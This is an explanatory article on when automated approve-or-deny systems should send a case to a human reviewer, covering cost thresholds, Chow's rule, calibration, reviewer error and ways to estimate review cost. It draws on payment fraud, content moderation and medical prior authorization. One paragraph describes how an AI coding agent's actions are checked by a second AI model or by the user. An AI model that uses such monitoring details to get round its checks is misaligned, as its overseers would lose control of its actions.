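# Pricing human review in automated approve-or-deny systems

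## Approve, deny or ask a person

An approve-or-deny system decides, one case at a time, whether something may go ahead. Banks use such systems for loan applications, shops for card payments, insurers for claims and social networks for posts. Software companies now use them for the actions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Many of these systems can also send a case to a person, who then approves or denies it. This is called a review, though the technical literature also calls it deferral, escalation, referral or rejection. A "rejected" case in this sense is one the system leaves undecided, and the person may still approve it.

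Human review takes someone's time, delays the decision and can itself end in a mistake. It makes sense only when these drawbacks cost less than the expected cost of letting the machine decide. Pricing human review means comparing the two costs for each case, instead of sending every doubtful case to a person.

### From a probability to a decision

Each case comes with data, such as an amount, an account history or a text. A statistical model trained on past cases uses the data to estimate p, the probability that the case is bad. A bad case is one that should be denied, and a good case is one that should be approved. The simplest system uses a single threshold, approving cases with p below it and denying those with p above it.

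Adding human review requires a second threshold. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the system decides alone below the lower threshold and above the upper one, and a reviewer gets everything in between. The review band is the range of p in which review is cheaper than both approving and denying, and well-chosen thresholds sit at its two ends. The review rate is the share of all cases that go to a person, and coverage is the share that the machine decides alone.

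Card payments follow this pattern closely. The payments company Stripe sells merchants a fraud filter, Radar, which scores each payment from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a score of 65 or more means elevated risk by default and 75 or more means high risk. Radar blocks high-risk payments and lets elevated-risk ones through, but for merchants on some plans it also queues the elevated-risk ones for manual review. This review follows a provisional approval, because the card network has already authorised the charge when a person first looks at it.

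A social media platform has to either show or hide a post while it waits for human review. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, therefore model two separate choices for each new post, whether to leave it visible and whether to queue it for human review. They cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the second quarter of 2023. That is four million posts a month for each reviewer, so the automated system has to decide nearly all of them without human review.

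The newest of the three examples is an AI coding agent that is about to run a command on a programmer's computer, which might list files or delete them. In Manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code stops and asks the user before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a second AI model checks actions in the user's place, though users can still write rules that require Claude Code to ask them about particular actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that the agent falls back on a person when it can't make progress, after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session. This fallback depends on a count of denials, whereas a payment filter would use a band of probabilities. Anthropic made auto mode the default after tests in which people approved most of the dangerous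 commands they saw.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents and found that they tended either to prompt the user frequently or to rely on an automatic checker that the user had little control over. Agents in general seem to lack a setting between these extremes. A system that accounted for how much an interruption burdens the user could ask about some actions and not others.

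### Two ways of being wrong

A wrong approval lets a bad case through, at cost A, and a wrong denial turns a good case away, at cost D. For the post, a wrong approval might leave a threat online, and a wrong denial might remove a harmless joke. For the coding agent, a wrong approval might let it wipe a database, while a wrong denial often just causes a delay, because the agent looks for another route. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that its checker can make both mistakes.

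A and D need not be equal, and they differ from one business to the next. According to Stripe's documentation, merchants are responsible for the payments they accept, including those that turn out to be fraudulent. A help page, *How Stripe's machine learning supercharges your fraud protection*, contrasts a low-margin T-shirt shop with a high-margin software firm. In an example with invented figures, a shirt sells for 20 dollars and costs the shop 16. A fraudulent order loses the shop 16 dollars of stock, while turning away an honest customer loses it a margin of 4. If the software firm sells a 20-dollar program that costs almost nothing to deliver, fraud loses it little beyond fees, while a wrong denial loses it nearly the whole 20 dollars. The two sellers could therefore be right to treat payments with the same p differently.

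Stripe lets merchants express this preference without specifying either cost. Its *Radar risk settings* offers a choice of maximizing protection, maximizing revenue or balancing the two, so the merchant is in effect choosing a ratio of A to D.

The costs also vary between cases within one business. When a customer passes 3D Secure, an extra identity check on card payments, liability for fraud typically moves from the seller to the card issuer, according to Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules*. The seller's A then drops to almost nothing, even if p is unchanged. Stripe also warns there that a badly set rule can block many legitimate payments, and advises merchants to consider reviewing a group of payments before blocking it outright. This is sensible if the review costs less than the errors it prevents.

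### Calibration

These comparisons work only if p is roughly right. A model is calibrated if about 10% of the cases it rates as 10% likely to be bad turn out to be bad, and likewise at every other probability.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives each of 1,000 payments a 10% probability of fraud. If the model is calibrated, about 100 of them are fraudulent, and the expected cost of approving each payment is 10% of A. If 200 are fraudulent instead, the expected cost is 20% of A. Suppose also that a review costs 15% of A, reviewers make no mistakes, and denying the whole group costs even more than reviewing it. In the case with 200 fraudulent payments, a firm that compares costs correctly but relies on the model's 10% approves all 1,000 and loses 200 times A. Reviewing them all would have cost 150 times A.

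A model can rank cases perfectly from safest to riskiest and still be badly calibrated. For example, Stripe presents Radar's score as a finer indication of risk level, and a merchant who wants to know what share of payments scoring 65 are fraudulent has to count them. The probabilities from modern neural networks are also often unreliable. But the decision doesn't need an exact p everywhere. Miscalibration does harm when it moves cases across a threshold. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that if the cutoff for deciding automatically is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

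### The price inside a fixed rule

Fixed thresholds are common, and Lykouris and Weng describe them as typical practice in content moderation. One such rule might be "review anything below 90% confidence", where confidence is the probability the model assigns to the likelier answer. Because the rule doesn't include a sum of money, it looks like a purely technical setting.

At a cutoff of 90% confidence, a calibrated model gets one decision in ten wrong, so ten reviews prevent one error. That cutoff is right only if a review costs exactly one tenth as much as an error. If reviews cost less, the cutoff should be higher so that people also review somewhat more confident cases, and if they cost more, it should be lower. Charoenphakdee and colleagues give the general form, known as Chow's rule. If an error costs 1 and a review costs c, the machine should hand a case to a person whenever its confidence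 is 1 − c or less.

Read backwards, then, any cutoff gives a price. The table assumes an invented review cost of 5 dollars.

| Cutoff for review | Reviews per error prevented, at the cutoff | Implied cost of one error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 25 dollars |
| 90% | 10 | 50 dollars |
| 95% | 20 | 100 dollars |
| 99% | 100 | 500 dollars |

Going from 95% to 99% sounds like a small tightening. It multiplies the implied cost of an error by five.

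The rule also implies a second price for a review. Confidence is 90% both when p is 10%, where the machine would approve, and when p is 90%, where it would deny. The possible mistake is a wrong approval in the first case and a wrong denial in the second. If a wrong approval costs five times as much as a wrong denial, the rule implies that a review is worth five times as much at 10% as at 90%, even though the same reviewer may spend the same four minutes on each. A single confidence threshold can be right at both ends of the band only if the two errors cost the same.

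The calculation also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. Muric and Minton state this assumption openly, along with the assumption that every review costs the same. This is a reasonable way to start, but tired moderators do make mistakes. A fixed cutoff also doesn't adjust when circumstances change. If reviews become twice as expensive and the cutoff stays at 90%, the implied cost of an error doubles, even though nobody has decided that errors matter more.

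### Three lines of research

The oldest line of research, on what researchers call the reject option, concerns when a machine should refuse to answer, given what a refusal costs. It began with machines that read printed characters. *A pattern identification system using linear decision functions* (Griffin, King and Tunis, 1963) describes an early one for the banking industry, which compared the magnetic signal of each character with fourteen stored patterns and reported a failure if none fitted clearly better than the rest. A stricter test meant fewer misread characters and more unread ones. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treats the choice of how strict to be as a problem of statistical decision. Every outcome is given a cost, and the machine picks whatever has the lowest expected cost. A refusal normally has a higher cost than a correct answer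 and a lower cost than a wrong one. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives how the error rate and the refusal rate depend on each other in such a system. Griffin, King and Tunis had already noted, however, that a fixed cost for each kind of outcome is not always tenable.

Selective classification sets a limit on the error rate instead of a cost for refusing. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name for the whole field of classifiers that may decline to answer. Their example is a user who will accept errors in at most 2% of the answered cases and wants as many answers as possible within that limit. They then studied problems where no errors are allowed and one of the candidate rules is perfect. A system can avoid all errors on these problems by answering only where every candidate rule that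 fits the training data gives the same answer. With finitely many candidates and enough data, it can still guarantee to answer a good share of cases, but with infinitely many there is no such guarantee in general, and in the worst case it has to refuse everything. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) presents this approach and Chow's as two models of the same trade-off. An error limit suits an organisation that has promised a certain accuracy, but it still implies a price for refusing, because tightening the limit from 2% to 1% trades more refusals for fewer errors at a rate nobody has stated.

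Both of these lines of work end their analysis when the machine declines to decide. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) also considers the person who must then decide, and who is better at some cases than at others. Its approach, called learning to defer, replaces the older methods' fixed penalty for each case handed over with the error the person is likely to make on that case. In the paper's example, a model detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is unreliable on the rare kind without pigment. A fixed penalty would send all those patients to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at that kind, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues proved that the older approach is the special case in which the person's expected error is the same for every case. Deferral now depends on whether the person would do better rather than on whether the machine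 is unsure, and a system can learn this only from data on how people actually decide.

None of this work tries to measure what a review costs. Chow assumes the costs are set in advance, El-Yaniv and Wiener replace them with an error limit, and Madras and colleagues account for the reviewer's mistakes but not the reviewer's time. Anyone who runs such a system therefore has to work out what one review costs in wages, mistakes and delay, how much the review rate falls as that cost rises, and what to do when more cases deserve a review than the reviewers can handle.

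## How to choose the cheapest of the three options

Suppose a case has probability p of being bad. Approving it costs A if it is bad and nothing if it is good, so the expected cost of automatic approval, meaning the average over many such cases, is pA. Denying it costs D if it is good, which has probability 1 − p, and nothing if it is bad, so the expected cost of automatic denial is (1 − p)D. A review by someone who never makes a mistake costs only r, the direct review cost, which is mostly the reviewer's time.

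The system should pick the option with the lowest expected cost. Approving is cheaper than reviewing when pA < r, or p < r/A. Denying is cheaper than reviewing when (1 − p)D < r, or p > 1 − r/D. Review is cheapest when p is between these two thresholds, which are the ends of the review band. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, derives the same two thresholds from a more general rule with six costs, one for each combination of case (good or bad) and decision (approve, deny or review).

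A review can be too expensive for any case. Without reviewers, the system would approve as long as pA is below (1 − p)D and deny after that. The switch comes at p = D/(A + D), and this is also where automatic decisions are most expensive, because approvals get cheaper below that point and denials get cheaper above it. Both cost AD/(A + D) there. If r is higher than this, the better automatic decision is cheaper than a review at every p, and the review band is empty. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, derives this limit for a human expert whose investigation costs the same whether the case turns out good or bad. (He describes the limit as the harmonic mean of the two error costs, but it is half of that.)

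The limit is always lower than the smaller of A and D. A firm that denied everything would never lose more than D on a case, so even a perfect reviewer can't save it more than that. The T-shirt shop in Stripe's example, where approving a fraudulent order costs 16 dollars and denying a good one costs 4, should never pay more than 3.20 dollars for a review. If fraud cost the shop ten times as much, the limit would rise only to 3.90 dollars.

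This comparison assumes that a correct decision costs nothing. That works as long as A and D measure how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one. A shop that earns 4 dollars from an honest order can record a gain of 4 dollars for approving it or a loss of 4 dollars for denying it, but recording both would count the same money twice.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a firm decides 10,000 cases a day. A wrong approval costs it $200, a wrong denial costs $40 and a review costs $5. Review is the cheapest option when p, the probability that a case should be denied, is between 5/200 = 0.025 and 1 − 5/40 = 0.875. A review is worth at most 200 × 40/240 = $33.33, at p = 1/6, where approving and denying without review have the same expected cost.

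The day's cases fall into five groups. The table gives the expected cost of each option for a single case, assuming p is right and reviewers make no mistakes.

| Cases | p | Approve | Deny | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.01 | $2.00 | $39.60 | $5.00 | Approve |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | $10.00 | $38.00 | $5.00 | Review |
| 500 | 0.15 | $30.00 | $34.00 | $5.00 | Review |
| 300 | 0.40 | $80.00 | $24.00 | $5.00 | Review |
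| 200 | 0.90 | $180.00 | $4.00 | $5.00 | Deny |

With no reviewers, the firm would approve the first three groups and deny the other two, at an expected cost of $49,000 a day. Reviewing only the three middle groups would lower that to $25,800, including $9,000 for the reviews. Reviewing all 10,000 cases would cost $50,000, more than having no reviewers.

The band covers 85% of the possible values of p but only 18% of the cases, because most cases are almost certainly good. The 8,000 safest cases still include about 80 bad ones, and approving those costs $16,000, by far the largest item in the daily total. Reviewing all 8,000 would cost more, because a reviewer would have to look at 100 of these cases, at a cost of $500, to stop one loss of $200.

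### Chow's rule and unequal costs

If both errors cost the same amount, E, the thresholds become r/E and 1 − r/E. With c = r/E, this is Chow's rule again, and a case goes to a person if p lies between c and 1 − c. This range disappears when c reaches one half, because review then costs E/2, the same as the average cost of deciding by coin toss. Most research on the reject option therefore assumes that c is below 0.5.

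This theory allowed for unequal costs from the start, since Chow's 1957 paper let the designer weight each outcome. The single cutoff comes from the simpler case in Chow's 1970 paper, which treats all errors alike. *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) gives a rule for two-class problems in which the two errors have different costs and refusing to decide has its own cost. The rule has two thresholds, which can be found separately.

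Tortorella tested the rule on a small neural network that diagnosed diabetes from the records of 768 women, using seven sets of costs. In four of the seven, the thresholds came out in the wrong order, so the band was empty and no case was worth refusing. This happened because a correct diagnosis earned a reward and a refused case earned none, so each refusal cost a fee of 12.5 plus the reward it gave up. Refusing was worthwhile only in the three sets where an error lost at least twice what a correct diagnosis earned. Human review is usually better value than a refusal in this test, because it ends in a decision and the firm still gets the benefit if that decision is right.

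Later work relaxed the remaining assumptions. Pietraszek let the cost of handing over a case depend on whether it is really good or bad. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) states Chow's rule with a review cost that varies by case. In the worked example, a case with p = 0.05 is worth reviewing at $5, but if tangled paperwork raises the cost to $12, the firm should approve it and accept an expected loss of $10. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) gives the most general version, which works for any way of scoring mistakes. The machine should hand over a case when the expected loss from its own answer is at least the cost of handing over.

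Doctors have long used a rule with the same structure. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) consider a physician who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat without testing, depending on how likely the disease is. They derive one threshold between withholding and testing and another between testing and treating. Both depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

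### The cases most worth reviewing

Reviews save the most on the cases the machine is least sure about only when the two errors cost the same. In the worked example, where the costs differ, a review saves $28.33 at p = 1/6, even though the machine is 83% confident that the case is good. At p = 0.5, where the machine is least certain, a review saves only $15, because the firm could instead deny the case at an expected cost of $20.

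No confidence cutoff gives the right answer for all five groups. The machine is 95% confident about the cases at p = 0.05, which should go to a reviewer, and only 90% confident about those at p = 0.90, which it should deny without review. Any cutoff high enough to send the first group to review also sends the second. If the firm reviewed everything at or below 90% confidence, it would review the 200 cases at p = 0.90 and approve the 1,000 at p = 0.05, and its daily cost would be $31,000 instead of the lowest possible $25,800. Raising the cutoff to 95% brings the cost down to $26,000, which is close to the lowest only because few cases have a p near 0.90 and reviewing one costs just a dollar more than denying it.

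The two thresholds can be far apart. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a missed warning costs 100 times as much as a review and a false alarm costs three times as much. A 1% chance of error is then enough to justify a review when the model predicts that nothing is wrong, but the chance has to exceed 33% when it predicts trouble.

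The automatic decision also has to take the costs into account. A classifier that always gives the likelier answer would approve a case with p = 0.40, at an expected cost of $80, although denying it would have an expected cost of only $24. Yu and colleagues compare the answer of a fixed classifier like this with a review, so they never consider denying such a case. This makes no difference when a review costs $5, because review is then the cheapest option. But if a review cost $30, a firm using their comparison would choose it over the $80 approval and spend $6 more than the expected cost of denial.

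### Reviewers who make mistakes

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the firm's reviewers approve 10% of the bad cases they see and deny 5% of the good ones. A bad case that goes to review then costs an extra 10% of $200, or $20, on average. A good one costs an extra 5% of $40, or $2. Adding these to the direct cost gives

5 + 20p + 2(1 − p) = 7 + 18p dollars.

A review therefore costs more when the case is more likely to be bad. It costs the same as approving, 200p, at a lower threshold of p = 7/182, or about 0.038, and the same as denying, 40(1 − p), at an upper threshold of p = 33/58, or about 0.569. The band used to run from 0.025 to 0.875, so its lower end has risen only slightly, while its upper end has fallen by about 0.31.

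The difference has two causes. First, reviewers' mistakes cost more near the upper threshold. At the old upper threshold most cases are bad, so the typical mistake is to approve a bad case, which costs $200, and reviewer error adds $17.75 to the price of a review. At the old lower threshold it adds only $2.45. Second, the cost of approving rises by $2 for each percentage point of p, so a small increase in p offsets a more expensive review. The cost of denying changes by only 40 cents per point, so the upper threshold has to move much further to offset the same increase in the price of a review.

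At p = 0.70, for example, a denial costs $12 and a perfect review would cost $5, but a review by these reviewers costs $19.60 because they would approve too many bad customers. The firm therefore does better to deny the case, even though 30% of the people it denies at this value of p are good customers.

None of the five groups falls in the part of the band that has disappeared, so the firm still reviews the same 1,800 cases, but it saves less by doing so.

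| p | Best automatic decision | Perfect review | Review with errors | Saving per case, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $10.00 | $5.00 | $7.90 | $2.10 |
| 0.15 | $30.00 | $5.00 | $9.70 | $20.30 |
| 0.40 | $24.00 | $5.00 | $14.20 | $9.80 |

The expected daily cost is now $33,810. Reviewer error adds about $8,000 a day, nearly as much as the $9,000 the firm spends on reviews. Reviewer error also lowers the most the firm should pay for a review. At p = 1/6, reviewers' mistakes cost an average of $5 per review, so the limit on the direct cost falls from $33.33 to $28.33.

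The calculation has a close counterpart in medicine, where a test can miss a disease or find one that isn't there. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that such a test replaces the single threshold for treating a patient with two, whose positions depend on the test's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The firm's reviewers have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

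A medical test usually comes with published rates for both kinds of mistake, but a firm has to measure its reviewers' rates itself, and one average for each kind may be misleading. The model rated the bad cases at p = 0.05 as fairly safe, and a person who looks at the same data may well make the same mistake. If reviewers missed half of these bad cases instead of 10%, a review in this group would cost $11.90, and it would be cheaper to approve the cases without review. Review pays only if reviewers miss fewer than about 31% of the bad cases. Error rates can also rise with a reviewer's workload.

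### How accurate a reviewer has to be

For accuracy alone, the correct test is whether reviewers are right more often than the model on the cases they are sent. Suppose the firm sends N cases to reviewers, who decide a share q of them correctly, and the model would have decided a share m correctly. Review then changes the total number of correct decisions by N(q − m), which is an improvement only if q is greater than m. Yu and colleagues prove this as a general result. In their simulation on river-temperature data, the predicted break-even was 93%, and the actual crossover came between 90% and 95%.

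The model's share m has to be measured on the cases sent for review. In the worked example, the automatic decisions are right for 96% of all cases but only 83% of the 1,800 that go to reviewers. A reviewer who is right on 90% of those 1,800 cases may look worse than the model when compared with the 96% figure, but would correct more mistakes than they made.

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, though, and wrong approvals cost the firm more than wrong denials. At p = 0.05 the model approves everything and is right 95% of the time, while the reviewers are right 94.75% of the time. Reviewing this group therefore makes the firm slightly less accurate, but it saves $2,100 per 1,000 cases. In 1,000 cases the model makes 50 wrong approvals, which cost $10,000. The reviewers make about 5 wrong approvals and 47 or 48 wrong denials, which cost $2,900, and their time costs another $5,000.

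The opposite can happen too. The next table shows how accurate a reviewer must be for a $5 review to pay for itself, assuming the reviewer is equally accurate on good and bad cases.

| p | Automatic decision | How often it is right | Accuracy a reviewer needs for review to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Approve | 95% | 90% |
| 0.15 | Approve | 85% | 61% |
| 0.40 | Deny | 40% | 82% |

At p = 0.40, the firm denies every case because wrong denials are cheap, even though it is right only 40% of the time. A reviewer who was right 70% of the time would still lose the firm money, because they would approve three in ten of the bad cases at $200 each. For the other two groups in the example, even a perfect review costs more than the automatic decision.

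### When the probabilities are wrong

How much harm miscalibration does depends on which of the two thresholds it moves cases across.

Suppose the model estimates that 1% of the firm's 8,000 safest cases are bad, but the true share is 3%. Approving a case in this group then costs $6 on average, while having a perfect reviewer check it costs $5, so the firm should review them all. If it trusts the model and approves them, it loses $8,000 a day compared with reviewing. Now suppose instead that the model is wrong about the riskiest group, and that 85% of those cases are bad, not 90%. Denying a case in this group also costs $6 on average, so the firm should again review them all, but denying them loses it only $200 a day. The two-point error near the lower threshold costs forty times as much as the five-point error near the upper one because it affects many more cases.

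Errors near a threshold as low as 0.025 are also hard to detect, because bad cases are too rare there for a modest sample to give a precise estimate of their rate. If the firm checks 100 cases, it has a 37% chance of finding exactly one bad case when the true rate is 1%, and a 20% chance when the true rate is 2.5%, so finding one is weak evidence for either rate over the other. Yu and colleagues faced this problem with a threshold of 0.01 and only 1,195 past cases to learn from, and they conclude that a longer record is needed. A routine calibration check may miss these errors. If an analyst sorts cases into ten equal ranges of p, the groups at 0.01 and 0.05 both fall in the first range, although the firm should approve one and review the other.

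Errors in p weaken the case for a single cutoff even when all mistakes cost the same. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and refusals to decide when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports that this worked better for classifying remote-sensing images.

The exact value of p matters only near the thresholds, so a system can also avoid estimating it. Charoenphakdee and colleagues train classifiers to make yes-or-no predictions directly, such as whether p is above each threshold. In the worked example, the thresholds are 0.025 and 0.875, and a case predicted to be above only the first goes to a reviewer.

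Tortorella's method takes any score that tends to be higher for bad cases, tries different cutoffs on past cases whose outcomes are known, and counts the errors of each kind. It then picks the two cutoffs with the lowest total cost. The counts form a ROC curve, which plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of good cases wrongly flagged. The score needn't be a probability, but the future mix of good and bad cases has to resemble the mix the calculation assumes. *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (Santos-Pereira and Pires, 2005) connects this method with a generalised form of Chow's rule. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes the two as equivalent in theory and cites experiments on real data in which the ROC method did better. A likely reason is that Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody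 has in practice.

Even if the firm counts past errors, bad cases are still scarce at the lower cutoff. Near p = 0.025, only about one case in forty is bad, so the firm needs thousands of cases with known outcomes to place that cutoff with any precision.

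## Estimating what a review costs

The $5 review cost in the worked example was an assumption. A real firm has to estimate this cost, and reviewers' pay is only the most visible part of it. The full cost of a review is the direct cost r plus whatever else changes because a person decides the case instead of the machine.

The direct cost of a review is the time it takes, including any time the reviewer loses getting back to other work, multiplied by the hourly cost of that time to the firm. The price should also include any wait for the applicant, any appeal that follows the decision, reviewers' mistakes, and the delay each review adds for other cases in the queue. The value of what the firm learns from the reviewer's answer lowers the price.

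### From minutes to dollars

Suppose a reviewer at the firm earns $24 an hour and spends six minutes on a case. The reviewer's pay for that case is $2.40, which is less than half the true cost of the review. The table adds the remaining costs. All figures are invented.

| Step | Figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | $24 an hour | $24 per paid hour |
| Payroll taxes and benefits | 25% of the wage | $30 per paid hour |
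| Supervision, software and office space | $10 an hour | $40 per paid hour |
| Share of paid time spent on cases | 80% | $50 per hour of reviewing |
| Handling time | 6 minutes | $5.00 per review |

The 80% is easy to overlook. Reviewers spend part of the day in training, meetings and breaks, and the firm has to pay for that time too.

An estimate based on daily output already includes breaks. Home of Direct Commerce's *Inefficient review process hampers fight against online fraud* reports an undated survey of UK merchants in which each reviewer handled an average of 77 orders a day. Over an eight-hour day, that is 6.2 minutes of paid time per order. At $40 per paid hour, a review would cost $4.16. Dividing that by 80% to allow for breaks would count them twice.

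### Waiting and appeals

Delay costs the firm money when good customers leave while waiting for a review. In the 1,000 cases at p = 0.05, a review saves $2.10 after allowing for reviewers' mistakes. If 6% of the good customers whom the reviewers would have approved leave during the wait, at a loss of $40 each, the delay adds about $2.17 to the cost of the average review, which is more than the review saves. To measure this, the firm can hold a random sample of cases for as long as a review takes and compare the share of customers who leave with the share among similar cases it decides at once. Comparing reviewed cases with all the others would be misleading because the two groups already differ.

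The time staff spend on a request is a poor guide to how long the decision takes. US health insurers often require a doctor to get approval, called prior authorization, before they will pay for a drug. *Prescription Drug Prior Authorization* (Carroll et al., 2026) reviews 14 studies of what this process costs clinics and pharmacies. In one study, dermatology clinics in Utah spent a median of 13 minutes of staff time per request, yet 41% of requests were still pending when the 30-day study ended.

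An appeal can take longer than the initial request. In another study, pharmacists at a university health system spent an average of 74 minutes on each appeal, while specialised pharmacy teams elsewhere needed 15 to 24 minutes for an initial request.

The price of a review should include only the appeals that the review adds or prevents. Suppose that 10% of denied applicants appeal and that each appeal costs the firm $50 on top of the error costs already in the example. At p = 0.05 the machine would approve everyone, so every denial comes from the reviewers. They deny about 9% of these cases, and the resulting appeals add 46 cents to the price of a review. At p = 0.40 the machine would deny everyone, but the reviewers deny only 39%. Review therefore prevents appeals, and its price falls by $3.05.

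### Timing the work

The most direct way to estimate r is to time reviews, either from timestamps in the reviewing software or by asking staff to record their time. Timestamps cover every case with almost no extra work, but they include coffee breaks taken while a case is open and miss phone calls about the case after it is closed.

In the studies Carroll and colleagues reviewed, staff mostly recorded their own time, and some studies left out part of the work. One study measured 16 minutes per form, but a request could involve several forms. The Utah study left out doctors' time, a urology clinic left out conversations with pharmacies and patients, and a study of acne prescriptions counted only phone calls. Carroll and colleagues judged that all four had understated the cost. The remaining studies of physician practices found averages of 25 to 64 minutes per request, and those that also measured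 labour costs put them at $21 to $49 in 2024 dollars. None of the 14 studies included overheads such as rent.

The cost of a review also depends on whose time it takes. At an allergy clinic in Wisconsin, nurses spent 20.6 minutes on the average request and doctors 4.1 minutes. The doctors accounted for a sixth of the time but $21 of the $36 cost.

Wages can understate the cost of a review, even when calculated correctly. At an AIDS clinic in Alabama, staff time cost $21 per request, but the estimated opportunity cost, the value of what the nurse practitioner could otherwise have done, was $45. Opportunity cost is the better measure when reviews take skilled people away from other work. For a team that only does reviews, wages and overheads are usually close enough.

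A firm also needs the mean cost, rather than the median, to estimate its total. The median request in Utah cost $9, but the mean was $14 because some requests took far longer than most. Multiplying the median by the number of requests would understate the total by more than a third. Requests for biologic drugs took a median of 30 minutes, so a separate estimate for them would be more useful than one average for all requests.

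Most of these figures describe the applicant's side, since clinic staff prepare a request that somebody else decides. The exception is a pharmacy at a Veterans Affairs hospital, which decided whether to supply drugs outside the standard list. Its pharmacists and technicians spent an average of 24 minutes on each request, which cost $22. All 100 requests in the sample were ones they had not approved, and approvals may be quicker. The $49 figure covers the doctor's work, so it does not estimate an insurer's own review cost.

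The same problem arises with the CAQH Index, a regular survey of administrative costs by a US health-industry organisation. An early edition estimated that a manual prior authorization took a medical provider 20 minutes and cost $7.50, compared with 6 minutes and $1.89 for an electronic one (HIT Consultant, 2017). CAQH (2026) gives a similar time saving of 15 minutes for providers that use the electronic standard instead of fax, email or post. AJMC's *CAQH Index Finds $20 Billion in Cost Savings Opportunities* (2026) reports that the latest edition uses data from 600 organisations covering 63% of insured people, and that 40% of prior authorizations are now electronic. The Index measures the cost of exchanging paperwork, which may be why its $7.50 is so far below the estimates in the clinic studies, and it doesn't show what an insurer spends on reaching a decision.

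For fraud review, the published times come from surveys. Visa's *Masters of Balance* (2019) covers 2,769 fraud specialists in 34 countries, most of whom answered between April and June 2018. Merchants that rated customer experience, fraud losses and operating costs as all extremely important reported taking an average of 10 minutes to review an order, and the others reported 15. *Are you spending too much time on manual review?*, a web page by the fraud software seller Ravelin, gives a shorter time of 5.6 minutes. Ravelin credits this figure to a survey by the Merchant Risk Council, a trade association, but gives no year, so a reader can't tell which merchants it describes.

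| Work | Who does it | Average minutes | Labour cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing an online order for fraud | Merchants, 2018 | 10 or 15 | Not given | Visa |
| Deciding a drug request | One Veterans Affairs pharmacy | 24 | $22 | Carroll and colleagues |
| Preparing a drug request | Physician practices | 25 to 64 | $21 to $49 | Carroll and colleagues |
| Exchanging a manual prior authorization | Medical providers, early CAQH Index | 20 | $7.50 | HIT Consultant |

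### Dividing a budget by its cases

A firm that hasn't timed its reviews can estimate the cost of each one by dividing the review team's budget by the number of cases the team handles. This estimate includes the cost of idle time and management, and the firm already has the data.

Published survey figures are too rough for estimating the cost of a review. The Merchant Risk Council's *Global Fraud Survey Results 2021* covers 650 merchants surveyed in March and April 2021. They spent about 10% of their online revenue on managing fraud, with 36% of that going to review, and they reviewed about 20% of orders. These figures imply that review cost 3.6% of revenue, or $18 per reviewed order if the average order was worth $100. The 2019 figures were 2%, 42% and about 25%, which imply a cost of $3.36 per reviewed order. A real fivefold increase in two years is hard to believe. Typical values from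 separate survey questions probably can't be multiplied together to give a cost. Also, 18% of merchants in one of the two years and 30% in the other didn't know or didn't track their spending on fraud. The budget share for review is also too broad, because the *Global Fraud Survey Results 2019* combines review staff with business and administrative staff.

A firm that uses its own accounts avoids these problems, but it still gets an average cost. Whether to review one more case depends on the marginal cost, the amount that review adds to spending. In the worked example, $10 of the $40 per paid hour pays for supervision, software and office space. If the firm can hire another reviewer without spending more on these, extra reviews cost $3.75 each instead of $5. If the present reviewers have time to spare, an extra review costs almost nothing. If they are fully busy, an extra review replaces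 another one, and its cost is the saving the other review would have produced, known as the shadow price.

### Reading a price from existing thresholds

An organisation's existing review thresholds, like a confidence cutoff, also imply a price for review. Suppose the firm had inherited a rule to review every case between p = 0.04 and p = 0.80. The expected cost of approving a case at the lower threshold is 0.04 × $200 = $8. The expected cost of denying one at the upper threshold is 0.20 × $40, also $8, so the firm seems to value a review at $8.

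This calculation assumes perfect reviewers. Yu and colleagues include the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes in the price of a review, so it has to be subtracted to find the direct cost. At the lower threshold, the firm's reviewers make mistakes that cost an average of $2.72 per case, which leaves $5.28, close to the true $5. At the upper threshold, their mistakes cost $16.40 per case, which leaves minus $8.40. Unless the firm learns a great deal from these reviews, its upper threshold is too high for reviewers who make this many mistakes.

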